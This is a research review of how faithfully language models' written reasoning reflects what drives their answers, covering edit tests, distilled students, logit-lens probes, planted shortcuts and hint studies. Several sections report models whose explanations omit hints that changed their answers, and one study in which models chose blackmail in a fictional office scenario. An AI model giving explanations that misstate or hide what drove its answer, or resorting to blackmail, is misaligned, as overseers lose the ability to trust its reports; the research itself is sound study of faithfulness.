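Three of the four usual edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one of its questions, 30 percent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had to choose what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four, from 0.084, 24, 4.67, 7.2 and 15.6 percent. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2.

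The table applies each edit to this question. The paraphrase and the substitution are invented examples.

| Edit | Reasoning after the edit | Next step | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV." | The model answers at once | If it is still 7.2, the model did not need the other sentences |
| Mistake | The same sentence, then one that puts the second figure at 20 percent | The model continues reasoning, then answers | If it is no longer 7.2, the altered figure had an effect |
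| Paraphrase | "Three in ten Huhulians have a TV." | The model continues reasoning, then answers | If it changes, the exact wording mattered |
| Substitution | "24% of 65% is 15.6%", from a version where 65 percent own a TV | The model answers at once | If it is 15.6, the model followed the rationale over the question |

When Lanham and colleagues inserted the mistake, the model calculated that 20 percent of 30 percent is 6 percent. Since 6 was not one of the choices, the model picked 4.67. The researchers write that the model often takes the closest choice when its result isn't listed, but another choice, 7.2, was slightly closer. The edit changed the answer, but the new answer doesn't follow from the edited reasoning. A count of changed answers can therefore overstate how well a model follows what it has written.

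Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each rationale after every sentence in turn and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. Their score is the area above the resulting curve, which is 0 if no cut changes the answer and rises toward 1 as more cuts change it. They scored the effect of inserting mistakes into the rationales in the same way. The table shows results for four of the eight sets.

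| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA but less than 10 percent on OpenbookQA. On LogiQA, it had a fairly large effect on the answers but raised accuracy by only a percentage point. Whether the reasoning raises accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's answers depend on it.

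Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and replacing it with rows of dots gave no benefit. So neither the exact wording nor the extra computation seems to explain why reasoning helped this model.

Smaller models sometimes depended on their reasoning more than larger ones. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the largest model. But this doesn't extend to models the size of the T5 students. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and on six of the sets they changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model. Written reasoning seems to affect the answer most when a model can reason in writing but can't yet answer without it.

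### Small models given GPT-4's reasoning

Paul and colleagues used substitution with pairs of questions like the ones about Vulcan and Neptune. They measured the direct effect and the effect through the rationale as losses of accuracy, not as changes in the probability of one answer. Small models often can't write usable reasoning without further training, so GPT-4 wrote the rationales for them. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

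| Model | StrategyQA: through rationale | StrategyQA: direct | GSM8K: through rationale | GSM8K: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |

Flan-T5 is a version of T5 trained on many tasks, some with written reasoning. Paul and colleagues take its high scores as a sign that such training makes models follow reasoning more closely. That is plausible, but Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in size, architecture and training data. A comparison with an ordinary T5 of the same size would be more convincing.

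The measure also mixes how much a model's answers depend on its rationale with how good the model is at the task. If a model moves from one wrong answer to another whenever its rationale changes, its accuracy stays at zero and so does its score. On a third task, about cause and effect, the smaller models scored close to chance and showed small effects of both kinds.

Paul and colleagues then trained small models to depend more on rationales, with a method called FRODO. One model writes a rationale, and a second model receives it along with the question and produces an answer. For each question, a large model supplied correct rationales and counterfactual ones, which lead to a different answer. They trained the first model on both kinds with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the correct rationales relative to the counterfactual ones.

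The second model's loss is a weighted sum of three terms. Let r and y be the correct rationale and answer for question x, and let r′ and y′ be the counterfactual ones:

−log P(y | x, r)

−log P(y′ | x, r′)

max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

The first term trains the model to give the right answer after a correct rationale. The second trains it to give the wrong answer when the rationale supports that answer. In the third, h is the model's raw score for an answer, and the loss is zero only if the right answer scores at least 1 higher with the correct rationale than with the counterfactual one. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would train the model to do the reverse.)

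With a 3-billion-parameter T5, counterfactual rationales lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by 39.9 points after FRODO and by 32.2 after ordinary training on rationales. On QuaRel, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. Somewhat larger drops are expected after FRODO, because FRODO's second training term trains the model on something very close to the test. But accuracy with the model's own rationales improved too, so making a small model follow its rationales more closely did not make it less accurate, at least on these tasks. For the 770-million-parameter T5, accuracy was 4.7 to 5.7 points higher than after ordinary rationale training on all four datasets.

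### Students distilled from reasoning models

DeepSeek trained smaller models on the long reasoning traces of its model R1. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, had three of these smaller models answer before reasoning, then reason and answer again. Their answers changed in 65 percent of cases on average, compared with 25 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for two models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

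This amounts to removing the entire reasoning trace. The result suggests that the distilled students depend heavily on their reasoning, but the accuracy of their first answers makes this conclusion less certain. The table compares two of the students with instruction-tuned models of the same size on CommonsenseQA and on reading questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Model | CommonsenseQA before | CommonsenseQA after | LSAT reading before | LSAT reading after |
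|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82 | 80 | 73 | 70 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 66 | 17 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 | 86 | 87 | 82 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

On CommonsenseQA, both students' first answers were no better than guesses, and a random guess among five options differs from the final answer 80 percent of the time regardless of the reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student is very unlikely to lack everyday knowledge, since it answers 86 percent of the LSAT questions correctly without reasoning. More likely, it had trouble giving a usable answer when it had to skip the reasoning it was trained to write. Part of the 65 percent may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format.

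Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how undecided each model was before reasoning. If a model gives k options the probabilities p₁ to pₖ, its normalized entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The normalized entropy is 0 if the model gives one option all the probability and 1 if it gives every option the same probability. On CommonsenseQA, the average was 0.59 for the distilled students, 0.14 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for the full reasoning models. With five options, a model that gives one option about 96 percent and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.14. If it gives that option about 73 percent instead, the entropy is 0.59.

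The distilled students had higher entropy than the instruction-tuned models on every group of tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the students are usually uncertain when they start reasoning, so a changed answer often means that the student has settled on an answer, not that it has corrected one it was confident in. But an entropy of 0.59 still allows a clear preference, and on CommonsenseQA that preference was right no more often than chance. This would happen if, for example, the students favored a particular answer letter. StrategyQA was an exception to the wider pattern because the full reasoning models had the highest entropy there, at 0.72 compared with 0.46 for the students.

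The researchers also had the students answer after each step of the trace. The students' confidence in their final answer often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the student needed the whole trace. It could also mean that the last step states the answer and the student copies it.

There is direct evidence that these students take their final answer from the trace, but only from the place where it gives its conclusion. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked three R1 students (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides. They then copied internal states between the reasoning for this question and for a matching one about a hexagon. Copying the state at the word that named the answer moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other.

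### Comparing Qwen2.5 with its distilled versions

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of distillation by comparing Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled models of the same architecture at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models were instruction-tuned, so the differences may partly come from that training.

The researchers used the logit lens, a simpler form of the tuned lens that needs no training. After each reasoning step, they counted a model as committed if it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the two checks gave the same result, averaged over seven benchmarks.

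| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| 14 billion | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 | 55.7 |

Distillation had no consistent effect on agreement. Most of the drop at 32 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, and without it the drop is 1.2 points.

The kind of mismatch changed more. At 32 billion parameters, the share of mismatches in which the trace continued while the internal answer barely moved fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent. The share in which the internal answer and the text conflicted with high confidence rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. At 7 billion parameters, the first share was 53.0 percent for one model and 57.9 percent for the other, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which model had which figure.

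Li and colleagues also edited the traces of eight models, including the distilled ones. They replaced the text of a step where the internal answer had stopped changing with a passage of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 2.1 points when they replaced a randomly chosen step. The models apparently made little use of the text at steps where their answer had settled. But replacing even a random step had little effect, probably because long traces repeat themselves and the model could recover the missing information elsewhere. On one logic benchmark, however, replacing a settled step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

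### Removing the answer from the internal state

The logit lens can detect an answer that plays no part in what the model goes on to write. Li and colleagues tested for this by removing the answer from the internal state. A model's last layer scores each token by how far the state points in a direction associated with that token. If h is the state and d is the direction for the correct answer, with length 1, the altered state is

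h − α(h · d)d

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of the state that points toward the answer. The researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. They let the model write a new response and checked whether its answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows the highest percentage of such changes among the four layers they tested. ProsQA puzzles involve finding a path through linked categories with invented names.

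| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 8 | 7 |
| Distilled 7B | 12 | 38 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Distilled 32B | 40 | 55 | 10 |

The effects on ProsQA suggest that the internal answer often influences the output, and more so in the distilled students. But each 32-billion-parameter result comes from only 20 questions, so 55 percent is 11 questions. The stronger settings also push the state away from the answer instead of only removing it. With α = 10, the state points away from the answer nine times as strongly as it originally pointed toward it.

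Some of the altered models stopped writing sensible text. The 32-billion-parameter student, for instance, kept repeating "umpus", a fragment of an invented name. Such output counts as a change from right to wrong even if the model hasn't reached a different conclusion. Removing an unrelated direction at the same strength would show how much of the effect is general damage.

Removing the answer from a student model's internal state would not show whether the written reasoning matters, even if the result were clean. The student may reach its answer before it writes anything, or it may work out the answer by reading its own written reasoning. The answer ends up in the internal state in both cases, so removing it would have the same effect.

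### What can make an edit misleading

An edited sentence may be unlike anything the student would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in larger reasoning models, using a fictional office scenario in which the models sometimes chose blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When they had the model generate many next sentences and picked one that matched the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely.

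A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning. For the question about TVs, a better test would be to sample sentences until the student itself writes "20%" instead of "24%", then let it continue. But this method can only test mistakes the student can make.

A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning for GSM8K problems, it often rejected the altered steps and wrote correct ones. GPT-4's effect through the rationale was only 21 points, compared with 56 for ChatGPT, a weaker model. GPT-4 scored low partly because it read the reasoning carefully, but a model that never read the reasoning would also score low. If the student has to answer immediately after the edit, it can't write a correction, though it can still correct the mistake internally.

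Deleting a step has a similar problem, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the same idea each time it returned and counted the removals. Planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects.

Answers also vary between runs without any edit, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) accounts for this by generating 100 responses to each query with an inserted hint and 100 without.

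Substituting a different rationale can also have a misleadingly large effect if the rationale states the answer, because the model may just copy it. Lanham and colleagues found that the last steps of the reasoning almost always stated the answer, so they avoided paraphrasing whole rationales, which would have kept that statement in place. Paul and colleagues noticed that ordinary student models trained on rationales learned to copy the answer when a multiple-choice rationale contained it. One way to check for this label leakage is to cut the rationale before the answer first appears.

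Finally, reasoning can affect the answer without revealing what influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave R1's 14-billion-parameter student exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, added the beginning of its trace, and had the student finish the trace 100 times.

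The student gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included. The rise was usually gradual, so the student was probably doing more than copying a conclusion from the end. This is good evidence that a distilled student's answer depends on its written reasoning, because the student had written the trace. But the trace didn't include the hint that had shaped it, so a reader would not learn why the student chose that answer.

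### Why a zero means different things

A two-task student's text dependence is zero by design, however the student reaches its answers.

If edits never change the answer of a student model that writes its rationale before its answer, that is an experimental result, because the model had the edited text as input and still gave the same answer. It may have determined the answer earlier, ignored the text, corrected the mistake, or been unable to follow such an unusual edit.

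If an experimenter added a counterfactual rationale to a two-task student's input, the student would probably change some of its answers. Paul and colleagues found that such rationales lowered accuracy by 19.4 points on both StrategyQA and QuaRel even for a T5 fine-tuned without rationales. These changes would show that the student can use a rationale it is given, but not that it reasons this way when it sees only the question.

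## Planting shortcuts and changing the evidence

Even when a student has no rationale to edit, an experimenter can change the question or the training data and let the student generate its explanation freely. If the student uses its stated reasoning to reach its answer, a misleading pattern in its training data should affect its answers less, a hint that changed its answer should appear in its explanation, and changing the decisive evidence should change its answer. The table gives an example of each test.

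| Test | Example | If the answer follows the stated reasoning | If answering and explaining are separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcut | In training, every offensive post mentions a username and no harmless post does. The test post tells @AnonymousCookie about a film the writer wants to see. | The student finds nothing offensive to explain and answers "not offensive" | The student answers "offensive" because of the username, whatever it writes |
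| Planted hint | The student says a pear would not sink. With "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes" added, it says the pear would sink. | The explanation mentions the professor | The explanation gives some other reason, such as "A pear is denser than water" |
| Changed evidence | A paper reports a gain of 4.2 points. The experimenter changes this to 2.4 and asks how large the gain was. | The student answers 2.4 | Either answer is possible, depending on whether the answering skill uses the document |

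### Shortcuts already in the training data

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether explanations make students rely less on the shortcuts in real datasets. They fine-tuned two sizes each of GPT-2 and the encoder-decoder models T5 and BART, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The students trained with explanations saw each question twice, once with the answer alone and once with the answer followed by a human explanation, which is close to the MT-Ra form. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for natural language inference and from 1,000 to 7,598 for CommonsenseQA.

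The researchers looked for shortcuts, which are features that go with particular answers more often than chance would suggest. In the inference data, besides words like "nobody", they found that repeating most of the premise's words in the hypothesis signals entailment. In CommonsenseQA, answer choices containing "fountain" are right unusually often. A test question counts as easy if its shortcuts point to the right answer and hard if they point to a wrong one, so a student that relies on shortcuts should do much better on the easy questions.

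They also used two outside test sets for inference. In CAD, people had edited sentences so that the correct label changed. HANS tests whether models judge entailment by superficial matches in wording and syntax. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 answers, and the numbers in parentheses show how much adding explanations changed the result. For the gap, a negative change is an improvement.

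| Model | Ordinary test | CAD | HANS | Hard questions | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.37 (+0.21) | 57.85 (+1.04) | 51.30 (+0.96) | 56.86 (+1.41) | 25.44 (−2.73) |
| BART-large | 84.62 (+1.05) | 71.20 (+1.75) | 50.18 (+0.44) | 73.82 (+2.04) | 14.70 (−2.04) |
| GPT2-medium | 66.39 (+1.12) | 48.84 (+0.80) | 52.66 (+1.42) | 47.59 (+3.61) | 33.39 (−3.94) |
| T5-large | 84.03 (+0.26) | 71.08 (+0.62) | 51.54 (−1.13) | 75.45 (−0.42) | 10.46 (+2.06) |

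Explanations helped the BART and GPT-2 models only a little. With them, BART-large answered about 7 more of the 333 hard questions correctly. Every change in the gap was smaller than twice its standard error. T5-large gained almost nothing and got worse on HANS. All four models scored close to 50 percent on HANS, which a model can get by always giving the same answer.

With more training data, explanations began to hurt every BART and GPT-2 model except BART-large on the hard questions, and the gap between easy and hard questions widened. Both sizes of T5 did worse on HANS at every amount of data, but T5-large's gap narrowed with 5,000 or more examples.

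On CommonsenseQA, explanations generally helped BART-large and GPT2-large but tended to hurt the other four models when they trained on the full dataset. This test is weaker, because only 43 words counted as shortcuts, compared with 3,496 features in the inference data. About one word in 44 would pass the researchers' threshold by chance, so some of the 43 may not be real shortcuts.

The harm at larger data sizes is hard to reconcile with the idea that students learn to use the reasoning in the explanations to answer. If they did, 100,000 explanations should protect them better than 1,000. Perhaps learning to write explanations competes with learning to answer once labels are plentiful. That would also fit the finding that larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

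The content of the explanations mattered. When Ross and colleagues paired each inference question with the explanation for a different question, BART-large lost 2.51 points on the hard questions, instead of the 2.04 it gained with matching explanations. Having a second writing task therefore can't explain the gain. On CommonsenseQA, explanations of why the right choice was right raised BART-large's ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other choices were wrong lowered it by 4.1. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the loss.

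Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to these effects. Across the inference experiments, the correlation between the change in ordinary accuracy and the change in a shortcut measure was as low as 0.496, meaning that one explained only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can't control how strong a natural shortcut is, so in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023), Ludan, Meng and colleagues planted their own. For the username example, they selected 500 offensive posts that mention a username and 500 harmless posts that don't. A student could get every training example right just by looking for the @ sign. In their main experiments, they planted four less obvious shortcuts, such as the length of the input or whether its first noun is plural. Their models wrote an explanation before the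 answer, unlike those of Ross and colleagues.

The table shows results on a simplified version of e-SNLI, in which the model only decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Guessing would score 50 percent. The last column gives the correlation between the model's answers and the planted shortcut, where 1 means the answers follow the shortcut exactly. The last two columns are averages over the four shortcuts.

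| Model | Training | Accuracy, no planted shortcut | Accuracy, planted shortcut | Correlation with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | Answers only | 91.6 | 71.4 | 0.494 |
| | With explanations | 89.2 | 84.4 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3 Ada (2.7 billion) | Answers only | 88.0 | 59.1 | 0.754 |
| | With explanations | 76.4 | 62.7 | 0.599 |
| OPT (1.3 billion) | Answers only | 86.8 | 63.9 | 0.568 |
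| | With explanations | 72.7 | 59.6 | 0.363 |
| T5-Base (220 million) | Answers only | 86.6 | 68.2 | 0.505 |
| | With explanations | 55.6 | 45.2 | 0.248 |

Explanations protected the largest model well. They also halved T5-Base's correlation with the shortcut, but they lowered its accuracy. After this training, T5-Base was barely better than chance even without a planted shortcut. Random guesses don't correlate with a shortcut, so the lower correlation doesn't establish resistance. A shortcut test therefore has to report accuracy alongside the correlation.

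Irrelevant explanations also gave GPT-3 some protection from the shortcut. Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, so that they no longer fitted the input. On e-SNLI and a fact-checking dataset, the swapped explanations still raised accuracy by 2.85 points over answer-only training, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. The researchers suggest that even an irrelevant explanation may distract the model from the shortcut. In the one case where they varied the shortcut's strength, training with explanations did better only when the shortcut's correlation with the right answer was above 0.8.

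### Hints that explanations leave out

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation mentions a word that changed its answer. They trained T5-Base in the four designs of Hase and colleagues, including the two-task MT-Re, and inserted words into each question until the answer changed.

For example, an MT-Ra student read the premise "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar". It answered "contradiction" and explained that two women are not three women. When the researchers added one word to the hypothesis, making it "Three women are together at a bar", the student answered "entailment" and explained, "Two women are three women." The explanation changed to fit the new label and did not mention "together".

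For 65 percent of e-SNLI questions, the researchers found an insertion that changed MT-Re's answer, and in 53 percent of those cases they found one that the explanation did not mention. On CoS-E, the figures were 60 and 85 percent. These rates overstate how often a typical explanation leaves something out, because the researchers tried up to 32 insertions per question and a single unmentioned one seems to have been enough for the question to count. The serial designs, in which the answering model reads the explanation, did no better overall, so making the answer depend on the explanation's text evidently does not ensure that the explanation mentions what changed the answer.

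Atanasova and colleagues also turned students' explanations into new questions. In one task, the student must pick the sentence that goes against common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", an MT-Re student picked the sentence about monkeys and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation, the student picked its own explanation as the sentence that went against common sense.

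MT-Re contradicted itself like this on 36.9 percent of questions, compared with 22.7 percent for the serial design, ST-Re. This is fairly direct evidence that a two-task student's answers often don't depend on the facts it states. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many explanations contain negations, such as "Lawyers do not treat people", and the student may have reacted to an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

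Reasoning models also leave hints out of their reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions, with and without hints toward a wrong answer. One hint cites a Stanford professor, and another is a tag that seems to contain the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A separate procedure searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. For the models known to have 32 billion parameters or fewer, the table shows the percentage of switched answers where each method found an acknowledgment.

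| Model | Parameters | Claude's judgment | Keyword procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 billion | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| All 12 models | 7 to 685 billion | 69.7 | 82.6 |

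Claude judged that the smaller models failed to acknowledge between a fifth and nearly half of the hints that changed their answers. Size explained little of the variation across the 12 models (R² = 0.07), and the two 32-billion-parameter models had rates almost 25 percentage points apart. The kind of hint mattered more, with models acknowledging 79.4 percent of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key but 35.5 percent of hints about an answer they had supposedly given before.

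The exact rates are uncertain. Qwen3.5-27B ranks either seventh or first among the 12 models depending on the method, partly because the keyword match counts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The judging prompt also appears to have included only 4,000 characters of the reasoning, about a quarter of a typical OLMo-3-7B trace, so Claude may have missed later acknowledgments of the hint. Young lists all 12 models as trained with reinforcement learning and none with distillation, so the study can't show how distillation affects these rates.

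An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is also weaker evidence of imitation than it may seem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80 percent of their explanations left out a hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but without mentioning it, and attached it to the question with the hint removed. The hinted answer became more probable for all three models, so the hint had worked partly through the written reasoning, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment on R1's 14-billion-parameter student.

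Some omissions may happen because an explanation can't include everything. When the researchers sampled 16 explanations per question from Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned the professor in nearly 90 percent of cases. Sampling more explanations barely increased mentions of hints in metadata or of black squares marking an answer. This comparison relies on a weak automatic judge, since only 36 percent of the explanations it counted as mentioning a hint did.

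### Pairs of documents with different answers

An experimenter can change the right answer to a question about a document by changing one fact in the document. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about scientific papers. For each question, they edited the fact that determined the answer, updated every other mention of it, and left the rest of the paper unchanged. The student answered from each version separately.

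They were studying on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs. The student writes a response, and at every token the training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's probabilities for that token. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

For question q, let D be the original document with answer a, and D′ the edited document with answer a′. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on both versions, along with what they call evidence bypass:

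bypass = P(student answers a from D′ | student answers a from D)

This is the share of originally correct answers that the student keeps after the evidence for them is gone. The researchers also deleted the evidence altogether and counted how often the student correctly declined to answer. Finally, they measured the share of claims in its responses that the paper supported. The table gives percentages for QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers.

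| Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Bypass | Declines when evidence is missing | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

The ranking of the four students by original accuracy is exactly reversed on every other measure, so a developer who compared them on an ordinary test set would choose the one that used the evidence least. Training on the teacher's reasoning weakened the student's use of evidence more than training on answers alone did, the opposite of what we would expect if the student had learned to reason from the document.

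On-policy distillation raised accuracy on original documents by 3.4 points and lowered it on edited ones by 5.3, a difference of 8.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4). Bypass counts only questions that a student first got right, and those differ between students. This does not explain the rise in bypass, because cases where the student kept the old answer also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10 to 19 percent. Accuracy also rose on original documents and fell on edited ones for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and for both sizes on a second dataset.

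General sensitivity to edits can't be the cause, because accuracy rose by 3.2 points when the researchers only paraphrased the decisive passage. The student seems to have relied more on answers it already favored. Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student favored each original answer when it wasn't shown the paper. Distillation raised bypass by 5 points for the quarter of questions with the weakest preferences and by 20 points for the quarter with the strongest. Showing the teacher the decisive passage during training raised original accuracy to 60.6 percent and lowered bypass to 14.8 percent, so the loss isn't inevitable.

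Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary training examples can't prevent this problem by themselves. If every training question comes with only one document, then for any student that reads the documents, there could be another that ignores them and gives the same answers. Both would have the same loss on the training data. Asking the same question with two versions of the document that require different answers distinguishes the two students, because the one that ignores the document answers the same way both times and can be right at most once.

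### Right answers with made-up explanations

An explanation can pass the document test and still be unfaithful. Suppose the paper in the opening example reports its gain in both the abstract and a table. The student reads the edited abstract, answers 2.4, and explains that it found the number in the table. The answer depends on the evidence, and the paper supports everything the student wrote, but the explanation misstates where the student got the number.

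Xu and colleagues present their measures as tests of behavior, not of internal reasoning. They had to change every mention of a fact together to keep the edited paper consistent, so the pairs can't show which mention a student used. Changing only the table would help. If the answer stayed at 4.2 while the student still cited the table, its explanation would be wrong about the source.

A two-task student with separate halves for answering and explaining could also pass. If Jesse's room becomes 12 feet long instead of 11, both halves receive the new number. The answer changes to (12 × 15) − 16 and the rationale changes to "Jesse's room has 12 × 15 square feet", even though neither half uses anything the other computed.

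## Training a small model to follow its own reasoning

A student model that writes its rationale first can still answer without using it if the question alone is enough to predict the answer, and ordinary training does little to discourage this. Several groups have changed the training to tie the answer more closely to the rationale. Wang and colleagues designed SCOTT to make small students faithful by changing both what the teacher writes and what the student learns from it.

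### Making the teacher's rationales fit the answer

A student model can hardly learn to use rationales that are irrelevant to the answer. Wang and colleagues checked 100 rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42 percent added no information to the question and 37 percent didn't justify the answer.

SCOTT used GPT-NeoX as its teacher model. Given the question of whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the answer "no", the teacher generated an explanation that the back is part of the body and "not a fruit". It might have generated much the same explanation for the answer "yes", so SCOTT favors words that the answer makes more likely.

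At each step, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token t twice, once with the right answer a* in the prompt and once with an altered answer a′, which is either blank or wrong. The difference is the token's "plausibility growth":

G(t) = log P(t | q, a*, rationale so far) − log P(t | q, a′, rationale so far)

The teacher then writes the token with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a*, rationale so far) + G(t)

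In an example with invented numbers, "fruit" has a probability of 0.30 with either answer, while "labor" has 0.20 with the right answer and 0.02 with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding would pick "fruit". SCOTT adds the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, so "fruit" scores log 0.30 + log 1, or −1.20, and "labor" scores log 0.20 + log 10, or 0.69. SCOTT therefore picks "labor". When the altered answer was a blank, the real teacher wrote that manual labor can cause back pain.

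Three annotators judged 100 rationales for StrategyQA and found that 48 percent of the ordinary rationales supported the answer, compared with 58 percent when the altered answer was blank and 63 percent when it was wrong. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and over a third of the rationales in the best group did not support the answer. One rationale they preferred to the ordinary version was that a dozen pickles are bad for hypertension because they contain about 0.5 grams of sodium and the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams. But 0.5 grams is only about a fifth of the daily amount, which if anything supports the opposite answer.

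### Training the student on wrong answers

The student is a rationale-first T5 with 3 billion parameters. It trains on the teacher's rationales in the usual way, but it also learns to give a wrong answer when the rationale supports one. To create these examples, the researchers give the teacher a wrong answer a′ as if it were right and collect the rationale r′ that it writes. The student's loss is

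−log P(r, a* | q) − log P(a′ | q, r′)

The added term scores only the answer, so the student is not trained to write r′. For the strawberry question, r′ might be that picking fruit is gentle exercise that eases back pain, and the student would have to answer yes. A student that answered from the question alone would still answer no and have a high loss. The FRODO method of Paul and colleagues has a similar term.

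Every example also carries a tag, [Factual] or [Counterfactual]. Amazon's *Teaching language models to reason consistently* explains that the tags keep the student from getting confused when the same question appears with different answers. But the tags also let the student get around the training. Under [Factual], the rationale always leads to the right answer, so the student can answer from the question alone. Under [Counterfactual], it can reverse the answer it would otherwise give if the question is yes-or-no, as in two of the four datasets, StrategyQA and CREAK (a set of true-or-false claims). For the other two, CommonsenseQA and QASC (eight-choice science questions), the researchers chose the wrong answer at random, so the student has to read the rationale to find it under [Counterfactual].

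### What SCOTT changed

Wang and colleagues compared their students with students trained on human rationales and on ordinary rationales from GPT-NeoX, averaging over five runs. They measured faithfulness by the simpler form of LAS, the overall gain in an observer's accuracy, with T5-Large as the observer. Students of the improved teacher generally scored higher than the others, and training on wrong answers raised their scores further. All the students were about equally accurate, though the one trained on human rationales was slightly ahead.

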